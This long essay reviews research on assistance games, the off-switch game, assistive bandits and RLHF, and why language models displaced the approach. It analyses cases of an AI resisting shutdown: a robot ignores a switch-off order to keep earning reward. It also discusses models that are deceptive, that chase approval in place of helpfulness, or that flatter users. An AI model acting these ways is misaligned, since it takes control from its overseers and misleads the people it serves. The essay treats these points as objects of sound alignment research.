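Armstrong and Mindermann wrote that their result was "no reason for despair". People judge one another's wishes and weaknesses all the time, and their judgments often agree, so they must share assumptions that do not come from observation. A designer could try to write those assumptions down and give them to the machine. Armstrong and Mindermann also saw promise in starting with a roughly rational planner and adjusting it to fit what a person does. Their theorem shows that the problem requires assumptions beyond the observed behavior, but leaves open how hard those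 assumptions are to find.

A milder form of the ambiguity appears even when the human is perfectly rational. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* uses the term "inference ceiling" for cases where every action that is best for the human's real goal is also best for some other goal. Suppose a robot considers two goals equally likely. The real goal has one best action, and the other goal has two equally good ones, one of which is the same action. If the human takes the shared action, the robot's belief in the real goal rises from 50% to 67%, and making her more rational would not raise it further. To raise it further, she would have to choose her actions to teach the robot, as in the paperclip example from the original CIRL paper.

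### Small changes to the off-switch game

The original off-switch result also depends on the game being very simple. *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* changes three of the game's assumptions, one at a time, and tests whether the robot still obeys.

In the original game, the robot makes a single decision. The essay extends this to 100 rounds with two possible actions, A and B. In the first round, the robot proposes A, and the human tells it to switch off. The robot correctly concludes that A is harmful. It would switch off if no rounds were left, but 99 remain and B might be useful, so it has a reason to stay on.

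Suppose B is equally likely to be worth 1 or −1 in each round. If the robot switches off, it gets nothing more. If it ignores the order, stays idle for the rest of the round and then proposes B, it has a 50% chance of earning 99, so disobeying is worth 49.5 on average. The robot therefore stays on against the human's order because it is trying to serve her.

The essay offers a simple fix. The human could say only "go ahead" or "switch off", so the robot could not tell whether she objected to A or wanted the robot off altogether. If she can also say "wait", she will say that when she merely dislikes A. An order to switch off then means that nothing else is worth trying, and the robot has no reason to ignore it.

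The assumption that the human never errs is harder to replace. Over many rounds, the robot has to propose long plans, and people are worse at judging a long plan than a single step. As the plans grow, the human's orders become less reliable, so the robot has more reason to override them. The essay suggests that the robot should ask only about small steps. A commenter objected that small steps are not always easy to judge, since nobody can tell whether an AI system's message is safe by approving it one bit at a time. The commenter thought the real problem was the robot's wrong model of the human, since a robot that knows exactly how she errs can allow for her errors.

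Asking about every step also takes up the human's time. A household robot that wants permission before it picks up each mug is useless, so a good one will sometimes act without asking. The essay has no full repair for this and suggests that some loss of corrigibility may be acceptable. In most of its examples, the disobedient robot waits or looks for more information, and it is unlikely to go ahead with the plan that the human rejected. (The partially observable off-switch game, a later variant, drops a further assumption, that both players see everything that matters.)

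These repairs show that the framework could still produce new results. But each one applies to a particular version of the game, and none gives a general guarantee for a person who makes mistakes and has limited time.

### People who are still learning what they want

Every game so far assumes that the human knows her own reward function. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) dropped that assumption. A multi-armed bandit, named after slot machines, is a standard problem about learning by trial and error. The player has several arms to pull, each paying out at its own unknown rate, and must find the best one without wasting too many pulls on the others.

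In the assistive version, the human names the arm she wants to pull. The robot then pulls that arm or a different one, and she sees the payout. The robot never sees the payouts, so it has to infer which arm is best from her requests. The situation is like that of a robot helping someone arrange a desk while she is still trying out arrangements.

If the person already knows which arm is best and only slips occasionally, the robot can easily help her by pulling the arm she has asked for most often, and it will make only a limited number of mistakes. The same rule can fail badly if she is still learning. For example, she might try an unfamiliar arm once, have bad luck, and go back to one she knows. The robot then sees her ask repeatedly for the familiar arm and concludes that it is the best. Neither of them tries the other arm again, and if that arm was better, she loses a little in every round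 from then on.

Chan and colleagues proved that this happens with a probability above zero. A person who always picks the arm that has worked best so far can also get stuck this way on her own, but a robot that knows she is learning can get her unstuck by making her try each arm from time to time. As long as she asks most often for the arm with the best record, the pair will eventually settle on the best arm.

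They also found that a better learner does not always make a better partner. Someone who stays with an arm after a win and switches at random after a loss does poorly alone, because she keeps abandoning good arms. But the robot can infer from each of her requests exactly whether the last pull won. With the right robot, she can do as well as the best possible player.

To test the results, Chan and colleagues trained robots to help simulated people choose among four arms over 50 rounds. The table shows the change in total winnings compared with the person playing alone, for a robot with the correct model of how the person learns and for one that assumes she already knows the best arm.

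| How the simulated person plays | Robot with the correct model | Robot that assumes she already knows |
|---|---|---|
| Picks the best arm so far, with occasional random choices | +2.13 | −3.95 |
| Keeps an arm after a win, switches after a loss | +3.75 | −1.97 |
| Picks each arm as often as it seems likely to be the best | +0.60 | −0.19 |
| Favours arms that could plausibly turn out well | +2.43 | +1.28 |
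| Plays a near-optimal strategy | −0.71 | −1.50 |

The robot that ignored learning left four of the five people worse off than if it had not helped them. In a separate test with only five choices, its estimate of the payout rates was worse than its starting guess for three of the five people. A robot that expected the wrong kind of learning often did harm too. The person in the first row benefited only from the robot trained for her exact way of playing.

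Chan and colleagues acknowledged as limitations that their study involved no real people and that its setting never changed, with the same four arms in every round. The roboticists Koller, Patten and Vincze extended the model in *Risk-Averse Biased Human Policies in Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit Settings* (2021). With household robots in mind, they adapted it for people who avoid risk and allowed the robot to see the rewards. Their evaluation was brief.

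### Chan's verdict

Lawrence Chan, the paper's lead author, recalled in 2026 that he had begun the project as a CHAI intern in June 2017 with a much more general model, in which the human could be learning her preferences in any environment. The mathematics became difficult almost immediately. In CIRL the robot keeps a probability distribution over the human's reward. If she is still learning, the robot needs a distribution over her own distribution over the reward, which is far larger, and the standard solution methods of the time could not handle it. Chan instead trained a neural network to play the robot's part. This produced good strategies, but not a way to build the insight about learning into a practical algorithm.

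Chan and his co-authors submitted the work to ICML, a leading machine learning conference, which rejected it in April 2018. Reviewers asked why the experiments were mostly on bandits when the framework was so general, and what readers should conclude from them. The team cut the paper down to the bandit problem, and a smaller conference on human-robot interaction accepted it. Chan now thinks the cut removed most of what had made the idea interesting.

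He said that almost nobody in AI safety built on the paper, mainly because assistance games never caught on. He thought they were too hard to apply to large models and complicated settings, and "just not very fruitful" as theory.

Chan was criticising his own work from first-hand experience, which makes him more believable than a rival would be. But he was writing quickly, seven years after the paper came out, when he had moved on to evaluating AI systems and already knew which methods had won. His experience is mostly of one project, which suffered from a rushed submission and a part-time author as well as difficult mathematics.

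Chan complained that the games were hard to apply and that the theory was unfruitful. Better algorithms would answer only the first complaint, for which he has direct evidence, since he spent months looking for a way to solve his own model. His evidence that the theory was unfruitful is mainly that people have largely abandoned this kind of work, and he assumes they had a good reason. Whether they did is the question here, and people may leave a productive subject because another one offers better jobs or faster results. Shah, who knew the theory at least as well, also stopped working on it because he could not see how to apply it to the systems he expected, but he still considered it a very good framework.

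## Why did language models make the framework harder to apply?

Shah thought assistance games were a poor fit for deep learning because developers train a neural network and cannot simply program it to be the careful assistant the theory describes. Language models, now the leading example of such networks, also learn a great deal from text about what people want, so the Berkeley group's plan to infer this from people's actions came to look less necessary.

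### A program that nobody wrote

An assistance game is easiest to apply to a planner, a program that predicts where each possible action leads and picks the one with the highest expected reward. Because engineers write the parts of a planner separately, they can make it an assistant by replacing its fixed reward function with a belief state that covers many reward functions, and adding a rule for updating that belief state whenever the human acts. The search for good actions can stay mostly the same.

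A neural network has no such part to replace. It is a long series of calculations controlled by adjustable numbers called weights, and each setting of the weights amounts to a different program. Developers choose a measure of success, and a training procedure changes the weights a little at a time until the program scores well. *Supplement to why AI alignment could be hard*, an explainer on the blog Cold Takes, describes machine learning as "searching over computer programs" instead of writing one.

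Shah based his objection on this picture. He set it out in an online comment, and it has four steps:

1. In deep learning, the intelligent thing is the program that training finds, rather than the search that found it.
2. To be safe in the way an assistance game promises, the learned program itself would have to reason as an assistant. It would have to stay unsure what people want and reduce that uncertainty by watching them.
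3. Developers do not design the learned program. They only constrain what it does on the inputs they use in training.
4. Many programs behave correctly on those inputs. Some of them reason like an assistant and some do not.

The framework therefore describes the program that developers should want but gives them no way to get it. Shah added that anyone who tries to solve this problem ends up rediscovering many of the research directions that other alignment researchers already work on.

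The constraint can be weak. Suppose an assistant may receive twenty kinds of request, and for each kind must either act at once or ask a question first. If training covers fifteen of them, 32 different rules agree on all fifteen, and any two of those rules differ on at least one of the other five. One rule might come from weighing what the user could mean, and another from asking whenever a request is short. Both earn a perfect score in training, so the developers cannot tell from the score which one they have.

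On Filan's podcast, AXRP (2020), Shah described a related problem from his own experiments. He and his colleagues trained a system with two parts, one representing a person's reward function and the other representing the planning that turns it into behaviour. When they trained both parts together only to match the person's behaviour, the system succeeded, but the reward part was close to arbitrary, and optimising it earned about zero real reward on average. Armstrong and Mindermann had analysed the same ambiguity, which extra assumptions about the person can reduce. A large language model is even harder to interpret, because nobody has labelled any part of it as the reward.

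The objection is specific to deep learning. Shah wrote that he would be "pretty excited" about assistance games if advanced AI seemed likely to come from explicit hierarchical planning or search. He probably wrote this in 2022 or later, since a reply in the same discussion cites a December 2021 report from the Alignment Research Center. He had expressed a milder version of this worry in a note on Filan's June 2021 interview with Hadfield-Menell. He thought the games were a good way to analyse how a large network should behave in use, but he was less sure what they implied about training, when there is usually no human in the loop. In Russell's account of the games, by contrast, the machine receives information about people's wishes while it is running.

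These remarks all came after CHAI's output on the games had fallen, so they do not prove that Shah's argument influenced researchers' choices in 2019 or 2020. The argument could have occurred to them then, because it depends on deep learning in general and applies equally to a game-playing network. Shah, by then an outsider, also had the impression that many of CHAI's graduate students were focused on neural networks. If he was right, the technology had also changed what people worked on inside the centre.

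Other critics did not think deep learning was the main problem. One argued that 99% of the problem lies in the rule a machine uses to turn evidence into beliefs about values, and that CIRL moves the problem into this rule and then does not address it. That objection applies equally to planners and neural networks. Shah replied that someone who wants to reach the Moon should be excited to discover the rocket equation, even though 99% of the work still lies ahead. He gave about a 50% chance that a serious attempt at assistance games would fail because of a theoretical objection unrelated to deep learning, but he thought people should obviously make the attempt if that were the only objection.

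### What the models learned from text

The original case for learning preferences from behaviour began with the difficulty of writing them down. In Quanta Magazine's *Artificial Intelligence Will Do What We Ask. That's a Problem* (2020), Russell argued that nobody could list every goal, exception and caveat in a reward function and weight each correctly, so the machine would have to learn from what people do.

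Text can be much more informative than actions. In the earlier example, two choices of coffee made the machine 88% sure that the woman preferred it. If she had written that she would love some tea but the tea there was terrible, that one sentence would have overturned the conclusion and explained both choices. Language models train on huge numbers of sentences like this, along with advice columns, complaints, reviews and arguments about right and wrong. Their basic task is to predict the next word, and they do it better if they pick up patterns in what people want and what upsets them. They can learn these patterns without anyone specifying a set of reward functions or a value of λ.

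segyges, in *Against doom and pause AI*, quotes a strong version of this view, on which human values are fairly simple and a network learns them almost free of charge because people love to discuss them. Nora Belrose, an AI researcher, took a similar position in the discussion of her essay on proposals to halt AI development. Belrose, in *AI pause will likely backfire* (2023), described the training data as "dripping with human values and concepts".

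Text also helps with the problem that Armstrong and Mindermann identified, because people's writing contains many of the shared assumptions that behaviour alone cannot supply. A novelist who explains that a character turned down a job out of pride supplies a piece of the "planner" that an IRL researcher would otherwise have to build by hand. A network trained on enough novels can learn to explain behaviour in the same way, though it learns what people believe about one another, including their mistakes. The theorem still holds, but a designer has less need to write the assumptions down.

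Russell partly anticipated this in an essay for BBVA OpenMind, written before the boom in language models. He expected that within a decade systems would be able to take in "the sum total of human knowledge" and answer questions about it. He thought they would still be far from human-level AI, because nobody knew how to make a machine invent useful high-level actions such as "write slides for tomorrow's lecture".

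A system can know what people want without acting on it, just as a con artist can understand his victims' wishes very well without serving them. A network that predicts text will continue a villain's speech about as readily as a nurse's, because its data contains both. Developers then train the network further to be helpful, but Shah's objection applies again because this training also works on its behaviour. A program that uses its knowledge of people to work out which answers will earn approval could score just as well as the program developers want, which uses that knowledge to serve people.

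Belrose agreed that the crucial question is whether good behaviour in training carries over to new situations, and she was optimistic that it would. She argued that gradient descent, the standard training procedure, tends to favour the simplest solution that performs well, and that a secret plan to harm people would add complexity without improving the score. This responds to the fourth step of Shah's argument, since many programs may fit the training data but gradient descent does not choose among them at random. One commenter replied that developers select for behaviour they can observe, whereas alignment depends on what happens inside the network.

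Shah was less confident than either of them. In 80,000 Hours' *Rohin Shah on DeepMind*, he disagreed with machine learning researchers who think that training on a sensible reward function is enough. He also thought nobody had a compelling argument that AI made by machine learning would be dangerous by default, or that it would be safe. A recent case counts against relying on the simplest solution. According to The Information's *Aligning AI With Human Goals Might Be Impossible* (2026), OpenAI scrapped the model it had planned to release as GPT-6.1 Astra after tests showed that it was deceptive and misaligned in other ways. A system needs some grasp of what people believe and expect in order to deceive them, so ignorance of human wishes is unlikely to explain this result.

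General knowledge of human wishes is also not enough to determine what a particular user wants today. In an assistance game, the machine can ask. *Assistance with Large Language Models* (2022), a workshop paper, applied this idea to OpenAI's GPT-3. Earlier researchers had solved toy assistance games with exact methods or deep reinforcement learning. This paper instead used behavioural cloning, in which a network learns to copy examples, to train GPT-3 to answer clear questions directly, ask what vague ones meant, and use the replies. After this training, GPT-3's answers were more accurate.

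The fine-tuned model asks clarifying questions much as a player in an assistance game would. It might be weighing several interpretations of the request, or it might ask because the vague questions in its training examples were followed by clarifying questions. Copying examples produces the behaviour in either case. Which explanation is right may hardly matter for a question-answering system, but it would matter a great deal if the system had to decide whether to let somebody switch it off.

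Better knowledge of human wishes can weaken the reason for deferring, because the robot in the off-switch game waits only while it is unsure enough about what the human wants. If training on text makes a machine almost certain before it meets its user, it starts close to the point that worried critics of fully updated deference, where it has little left to learn by deferring. Text reduced the need for IRL as a source of information, but it didn't settle whether the machine would have a reason to accept correction.

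### Were the games irrelevant to deep learning?

Belrose argued in her essay that safety researchers had achieved little before 2020, when GPT-3 gave them something like a general intelligence to study, and that a pause would return them to those conditions. Her examples included assistance games, which she described as "now widely seen as mostly irrelevant to modern deep learning". She cited Shah and Alex Turner, another safety researcher, in support.

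Filan disputed this in a comment under the essay. The essay's reference to Turner led to a page of short notes, where Filan found criticism of CIRL but no claim that it was irrelevant. The reference to Shah led to reviews of Russell's book and related papers. One of those papers was inspired by CIRL and did something similar with deep reinforcement learning, which suggests that the theory was relevant. Shah's review had warned that Russell's proposal would require changing the entire way people do AI. Filan answered that helpful chatbots would have required the same kind of change in 2016, yet they grew out of the deep learning of that time.

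Shah then joined in and rejected Belrose's account of his view. He separated the question of what an AI system should do from the question of how to make it do that. Assistance games address what the system should do, and deep learning is a way of making it do things, so the two are compatible. He and several CHAI colleagues had used deep reinforcement learning to solve assistance games. But he considered the second question more pressing and spent most of his time on it, so he was mildly against further work on the games.

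He also pointed out that ChatGPT and its competitors act very much like assistants. He counted this as a successful prediction but thought CHAI's work on CIRL had probably done little to cause it, so the research looked less useful to him in hindsight. When Filan asked Turner, he said he was moderately confident that the games were mostly irrelevant.

Only one of the two people Belrose cited agreed with her, which is weak support for "widely seen". Shah's account is more useful for explaining why the research narrowed. He knew that deep learning could solve small assistance games because he had helped to do it, but he still moved to other problems because they seemed more urgent. Researchers can leave a theory for this reason even if nobody has shown that it is wrong or out of date.

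Hadfield-Menell treats the games as a tool for analysis, which makes them relevant to any kind of AI. He told Filan that he wanted to analyse how people convey goals to machines. He considers ordinary supervised learning, in which people label examples for a network to copy, to be a language for specifying goals already. It works well for labelling images and lets many people without special training contribute cheaply. In his view, the people who build AI systems are the human player in a very large assistance game, with many people, changing goals and much hidden information.

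In one respect, language models raise questions that the theory of assistance games was made for. Hadfield-Menell pointed out that inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) treats everything people do as a demonstration, so they cannot describe their goals to a machine in words. They can only show it how they would like it to talk. Learning to predict text is similar, since the network learns how people talk. But a user who types an instruction chooses her words for their effect on what the machine does next, as the human in an assistance game does.

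He also suggested that developers ask where a system gets its information about what people value, and whether it gets enough. A large language model may have trillions of parameters, but developers make only hundreds of decisions about which data to train it on. The training text contains a lot about right and wrong, which may or may not make up for how few those decisions are. Researchers can study such questions without building a machine that solves an assistance game. For example, they can ask how badly things could go if the system is missing an important feature of the world, and whether showing it what to do is then safer than telling it the goal.

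This reading answers the charge of irrelevance, but it limits what the framework can offer. Hadfield-Menell told Filan that the analysis helps to set targets but does not directly provide "a recipe for how to implement those targets". A researcher who wanted to train a safer language model in 2021 would have found good questions in the analysis but no method for training the model.

### Russell's case against the technology

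Russell agrees that language models are a poor fit for his programme, and he blames the models. At an event in New Delhi in February 2026, he called the technology of training them on vast amounts of text "intrinsically unsafe" and said that no amount of papering over the problem would fix it (Mint, 2026).

Russell is concerned partly because these systems copy people. In *Ekspertas* (2026), an interview published by the Lithuanian news site lrytas.lt, he described the industry as building imitators of humans to explain why the natural use for such systems is to replace workers. But a machine that copies people's goals may also pursue them for itself, like the coffee-seeking machine in the CIRL paper. In Delhi, Russell said the risk comes from competent systems whose interests are not entirely those of human beings.

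Russell also has a more technical complaint, which he explained to the Estonian broadcaster ERR in *TI pioneer* (2026). He describes today's developers as training circuits. Before the Second World War, people wired circuits together for particular calculations, but they switched to writing programs as soon as general-purpose computers arrived. He finds it strange that AI has gone back to circuits. It did so because programs are powerful but fragile. A small change usually breaks a program, so a training procedure cannot improve it step by step. Russell would like researchers to look for programming languages that tolerate gradual change. He said the field has found something that more or less works and is rushing ahead with it.

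Shah calls a trained network a program and Russell calls it a circuit, but both mean something that no engineer designed. Shah took this as a fact that safety research has to work with, while Russell sees it as a reason to build a different kind of system.

Russell compared the enthusiasm for language models with the mid-1980s boom in expert systems, programs that applied rules taken from human specialists, to show that a dominant method can lose its place. Some researchers kept working on neural networks when they were unfashionable, and he said that large language models would not exist today without that work. The comparison is a good argument for letting universities continue unfashionable research, but a much weaker reason to expect assistance games to return, because most ideas that were out of fashion in 1985 stayed out of fashion.

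Russell's hope also depends on what current methods can achieve. He told the Hindustan Times, in *AGI will improve life, but it still several major breakthroughs away* (2026), that he had never accepted the argument that larger language models and more computing power would produce real intelligence. He cited the amount of data the models need to learn. In an interview with Amitabh Sinha of the Indian Express, *75 per cent chance Artificial General Intelligence will not succeed* (2026), he gave the present push for human-level AI about a 75% chance of failing for technical reasons.

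That leaves a 25% chance of success, which Russell finds the more frightening outcome. His programme would also have the least to offer developers in that case, because the most powerful systems would be learned programs of the kind Shah described. Russell told ERR that chatbots flatter their users because developers train them to please, and that the cure is a system that is never fully certain of its goal. Anyone trying to train a large network to be uncertain in that way would still have to answer the third and fourth steps of Shah's argument.

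## Why did RLHF displace structured preference inference?

In 2020 nobody knew how to build an assistant's reasoning into a neural network, but any company could use RLHF, which means paying people to say which of two outputs they prefer and training a network on their answers. RLHF requires less of the human than an assistance game does, and far less computation. By 2025, as *AssistanceZero* notes, RLHF and its variants were part of the dominant method for training general AI assistants. RLHF replaced assistance games as the method researchers turned to when they wanted a machine to learn what people want, though it did not displace them from any known product.

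### How RLHF works

RLHF usually starts with a model that developers have already trained to do the task tolerably well by copying good examples. The model produces two outputs for the same prompt, and a person says which is better. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) chose comparisons in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* because people found consistent comparisons much easier to give than consistent scores.

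The developers then train a second network, the reward model, to predict these choices. It gives each output a score, r, and the usual way to turn scores into predictions is the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical formula from 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)))

This is Boltzmann rationality with only two options and λ set to 1. The prediction depends only on the gap between the two scores, much as the gap between two chess players' Elo ratings predicts who will win.

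Suppose an untrained reward model scores summaries A and B at 0 each, so it predicts a 50% chance that a person prefers A. A person then picks A. The model's error is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to that choice, so here the error is 0.69. Training adjusts the model's weights to reduce this error. If the scores move to 0.5 for A and −0.5 for B, the predicted probability rises to 73% and the error falls to 0.31.

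If ten people compare the same two summaries and seven pick A, the best-fitting reward gap between them is ln(7/3), or about 0.85. The reward model learns only this gap, which is the same whether all ten people found the choice close or seven slightly preferred A and the other three thought it was terrible.

In the last stage, the original model becomes the policy. It writes new outputs, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm, often proximal policy optimisation (PPO), changes the policy's weights to raise the scores. The reward model can be badly wrong about outputs unlike any that people have compared, so the developers subtract a penalty for drifting away from the starting model:

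reward = r(x, y) − β × ln(π(y | x) / π₀(y | x))

Here x is the prompt, y is the output, π is the policy, π₀ is the starting model, and β sets the strength of the penalty. *REBEL* (2024), which proposes a different training algorithm, used a β of 0.05 in experiments on summarising Reddit posts. With this β, if training raises the chance of a particular summary from 1% to 20%, the penalty is 0.05 × ln 20, or 0.15.

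The penalty limits the effect of mistakes in the reward model but does not remove it. If training reached the optimum, each output's probability would be its original probability times exp(r/β), rescaled so that the probabilities sum to 1. With β at 0.05, a summary that the reward model scores 0.1 too high would be about seven times too likely compared with the others.

### How it differs from an assistance game

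Christiano and colleagues remarked that one could see their method as an instance of CIRL in which the human can only state preferences. This reasonably describes training, but the two approaches differ in several ways, especially after deployment.

| | Assistance game | RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Who acts | The human and the machine both act in the same setting | The machine produces outputs, and people compare them |
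| What the human needs to know | Her own reward function and, in the best joint solution, how to signal it | Which of two outputs is better |
| Uncertainty about the reward | It stays in the machine's belief state during use | The reward model usually gives a single score, and the policy has no explicit belief state |
| Value of asking a question | Positive if the answer could improve the machine's plan by more than asking costs | Positive only if people rate outputs that ask more highly |
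| Computation | Updating beliefs about many reward functions and planning for what the machine may learn later | Fitting a predictor to comparisons, then ordinary reinforcement learning |

The off-switch argument depends on the third row. After training, a developer can release the policy without the reward model. Even if the comparisons left a lot of doubt about what people want, the procedure doesn't require the policy to represent that doubt or act on it. Christiano and colleagues used an ensemble of three reward models and showed people the clips on which the three disagreed most, but they trained the policy on the average score. They wrote that it would be better to choose questions by the expected value of the answer, as an ideal player in an assistance game would, but left that for future work. In some tasks, choosing clips by disagreement did worse than choosing them at random.

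Clarifying questions are also harder to encourage with RLHF. Suppose a user asks for a birthday poem without saying whose birthday it is. If raters compare a finished poem with a question about the recipient, many will pick the poem, and the policy will learn to guess. *AssistanceZero* argues that training on highly rated single responses discourages both clarifying questions and hedged answers. A developer could instruct raters to reward sensible questions, but then the policy would ask because raters approve of asking. In an assistance game, no one has to reward asking separately, since a good answer from the user leads to a better poem.

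As Shah told the podcast TalkRL, RLHF could in principle produce a system that behaves as CHAI wanted, like a player in an assistance game, but it could equally produce one that settles on a goal and pursues it.

The last row of the table explains much of the difference in popularity. To learn from a demonstration, an IRL method has to compare what the person did with every other path she could have taken, and there may be an enormous number of them. A comparison has only two options, so the Bradley-Terry denominator has only two terms. Solving an assistance game also requires tracking a belief state and planning around future learning. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* presents what it describes as the first provably efficient learning algorithms for repeated assistance games, ten years after the original CIRL paper. By contrast, Christiano and colleagues could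 use existing reinforcement learning algorithms almost unchanged.

RLHF still contains a very simple model of the human. Christiano and colleagues assumed that raters answer at random 10% of the time, because people occasionally slip even when one clip is clearly better. *B-Pref* (2021), a benchmark for learning from preferences, uses the Bradley-Terry model without assuming that the rater's biases are known, and acknowledges that this could lead to poor inferences about what the rater prefers. The ambiguity that Armstrong and Mindermann identified remains, but RLHF made it easier to ignore, because a formula for how someone chooses between two short outputs looks much more plausible than a formula for how someone plans their day.

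### From a backflip to InstructGPT

Earlier researchers had trained machines from human ratings on simple tasks, often with features designed by hand. Christiano and colleagues, at OpenAI and DeepMind, aimed to reduce the amount of human feedback enough to train deep networks this way. These networks may need thousands of hours of practice. A reward model can score all of that practice, which is more than a person can watch.

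"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" tested the method on eight simulated robotics tasks and seven Atari games while hiding the true reward from the learning system. Contractors read one or two sentences about each task, then compared pairs of video clips one to two seconds long, typically taking three to five seconds per pair. With 700 comparisons per robotics task, the system nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning that used the true reward. With 5,500 comparisons per Atari game, it matched or beat ordinary reinforcement learning on some games, but it never got past the first level of Qbert with human feedback, possibly because short clips of that game are confusing.

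In their best-known result, on a task with no existing score, a simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons, which the researchers made themselves in less than an hour. Nobody could have demonstrated the movement by steering the robot's joints, and writing a reward function for it would have been hard, but anyone can tell which of two clips looks more like a backflip. Learning from comparisons therefore had a practical advantage over learning from demonstrations, because a person only has to recognise good behaviour.

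The labels were also cheap. Christiano and colleagues estimated that 5,000 comparisons took about five hours and would cost about $36 at the US minimum wage, while the computing for one Atari experiment cost about $25. They concluded that reducing the number of labels further would bring diminishing returns.

In their experiments, when they collected all the comparisons at the start, the policy later reached situations that the reward model had not learned about. In the tennis-like game Pong, the system sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, and it repeated the same rally endlessly. They concluded that people should generally keep giving feedback while the system learns. This brings RLHF a little closer to an assistance game, although the exchange still ends when training does.

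Three years later, Stiennon and colleagues applied the method to language in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020). They fine-tuned models with 1.3 billion and 6.7 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, trained a reward model on people's choices between pairs of summaries, and then optimised the summarisers against it using PPO, with a penalty for drifting from their starting point. Human judges preferred the results to the reference summaries 61% of the time, according to *A Survey on Neural Abstractive Summarization Methods and Factual Consistency of Summarization* (2022). The survey also gives an example from this method of a summary with factual errors, so a summary can read well enough to please a judge and still be wrong.

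*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang et al., 2022) then introduced InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI trained to follow instructions in general. Labellers compared answers from InstructGPT models with 1.3 billion, 6 billion and 175 billion parameters with GPT-3's answers, using the kind of prompts that OpenAI's customers submit. They preferred the answers of the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3.

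Labellers preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 of the same size 85 ± 3% of the time, but only 71% of the time when GPT-3's prompt included a few worked examples. These percentages correspond to gaps of about 1.7 and 0.9 on the Bradley-Terry scale, so a better prompt closed roughly half the gap without any training. InstructGPT was also trained on human-written demonstrations before reinforcement learning, so the comparison with GPT-3 measures the combined effect of both. Even so, the result was commercially striking. The cost of running a model is roughly proportional to its size, and customers could get answers that people liked better from a smaller model that cost perhaps a hundredth as much to run.

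### Why it spread

RLHF suited companies that already had large language models. It did not require a theory of how users plan, a prior over human values, or a new planning algorithm. The companies could train the same networks on the same computers, hire raters with no technical background, and see within weeks whether customers preferred the result. A researcher who improved the theory of assistance games had no comparable way to show an employer progress, since the largest example anyone had solved was still a toy problem.

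The advantage was smaller where the product was not already a large model. Recommender systems were one of the first uses that Russell and Hadfield-Menell had proposed for assistance games, and Shah hoped that companies would one day train these systems on people's judgments of what is good for them. On TalkRL he roughly estimated the cost of ranking Facebook posts with GPT-3. He guessed that an ordinary recommender performs about a million arithmetic operations per post, whereas GPT-3 needs several hundred billion for each word, so ranking might cost about ten million times as much. A chatbot company's customers were already paying for the large model, and the human ratings added comparatively little to the cost.

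RLHF also fitted a plan that some safety researchers already had. In *Post-mortem-ing my earliest ML research paper, 7 years later*, Chan recalled the naive strategy of learning a reward function from a database of human behaviour and then maximising it. RLHF keeps both stages but learns from direct comparisons instead, which avoids the hardest part of the inference. CIRL's inventors had criticised the two-stage plan itself, and that criticism still applies to RLHF.

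Given the dates, RLHF can have played only a limited part in the initial decline of work on assistance games at CHAI. Christiano and colleagues published in June 2017, early enough to influence what a student chose to work on in 2019. But the summarisation paper came out in September 2020, when CHAI's output on the games had already dropped, and InstructGPT followed in March 2022. Until then, RLHF was a promising research method with no famous product. It can better explain why few people took up the games after 2020 than why CHAI's researchers produced fewer papers on them in 2020.

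### Shah's case for assistance

While RLHF was moving from games to language, *Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning* (2020) argued that the field should pursue assistance instead. Shah wrote it with nine co-authors, including Chan, Rachel Freedman, Pieter Abbeel, Dragan and Russell, according to TalkRL's show notes. The paper compared two designs for a helpful machine. In reward learning, one module works out what people want and another acts on it. In assistance, a single system does both, so it can make plans that depend on what it expects to learn later.

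Their main example is a robot that has to bake a pie for Alice while she is at the office. It doesn't know whether she wants apple, blueberry or cherry, and it cannot reach her. If the three are equally likely, a robot that has to determine her preferences before it starts can either guess and be wrong two times in three, or do nothing until she comes home. But the crust is the same for all three pies. An assistive robot makes the crust, waits for Alice, asks which filling she wants, and finishes the pie.

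A robot that plans this way also asks better questions. Shah described a household robot whose only task at first is to learn its owner's preferences. It asks when she likes to eat dinner, then what colour she would paint her house, and eventually where she would hide if aliens landed from Mars. Each answer gives it some information about her reward function, but an assistive robot would not ask about aliens until there was some sign of them, because it takes into account which decisions it is likely to face.

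The assistive robot can also learn by watching while it helps. If Alice starts collecting ingredients, it can infer that she is baking and fetch a mixing bowl. A reward-learning robot could watch her make a whole pie and help with the next one, but it would not use what it sees to help with this one. Having it alternate between, say, ten steps of learning and ten of acting doesn't fix the problem, because the learning and acting modules still plan separately.

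The paper also shows that these benefits disappear when all the communication happens before any of the action, because assistance is then equivalent to reward learning. This helps explain why companies had little reason to follow Shah's advice. A chatbot in 2022 mostly answered one prompt with one response, which left little room to learn partway through. The pie example is more like a long task, such as writing a program over several hours, in which an assistant could start with the parts that do not depend on the user's answer.

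Shah and his co-authors assumed an ideal assistant and did not say how to build one. Shah told TalkRL that they had deliberately asked only whether the mathematically optimal behaviour was what people would want. An optimal assistant would have to keep track of every reward function Alice might have, and he called both that task and the equivalent planning problem computationally intractable. When the host asked whether he would continue this work, Shah said he still agreed with the paper's main point and would argue for it at DeepMind, where he then worked. But he had said what he wanted to say, and he thought developing algorithms for the theory was a less valuable use of his time.

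The paper appeared as a workshop talk at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, in December 2020. If it was the paper on assistance POMDPs that Russell had described as under review that September, the workshop was probably not the first choice of venue. Both *AssistanceZero* and a 2025 paper on the off-switch game still cite the 2020 version, which suggests that no main-conference or journal version replaced it. Researchers looking for a promising topic in 2021 would therefore have found the strongest published case for assistance in a less prominent place than the papers on RLHF.

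### Berkeley researchers study RLHF

Researchers in and around CHAI increasingly worked on human feedback themselves. Shah, Abbeel, Dragan and Russell helped to organise BASALT, a competition in which teams had to train agents for Minecraft tasks that had no reward function. One task was to make a waterfall and take a picture of it. Teams could use demonstrations, comparisons, corrections or handwritten rules. The winning entry relied on a lot of hand engineering and more than 80,000 labelled images, and a more general learning method came a close second. Shah wanted to hold the competition because researchers had been testing each new feedback method in their own environment, so nobody could compare the methods fairly.

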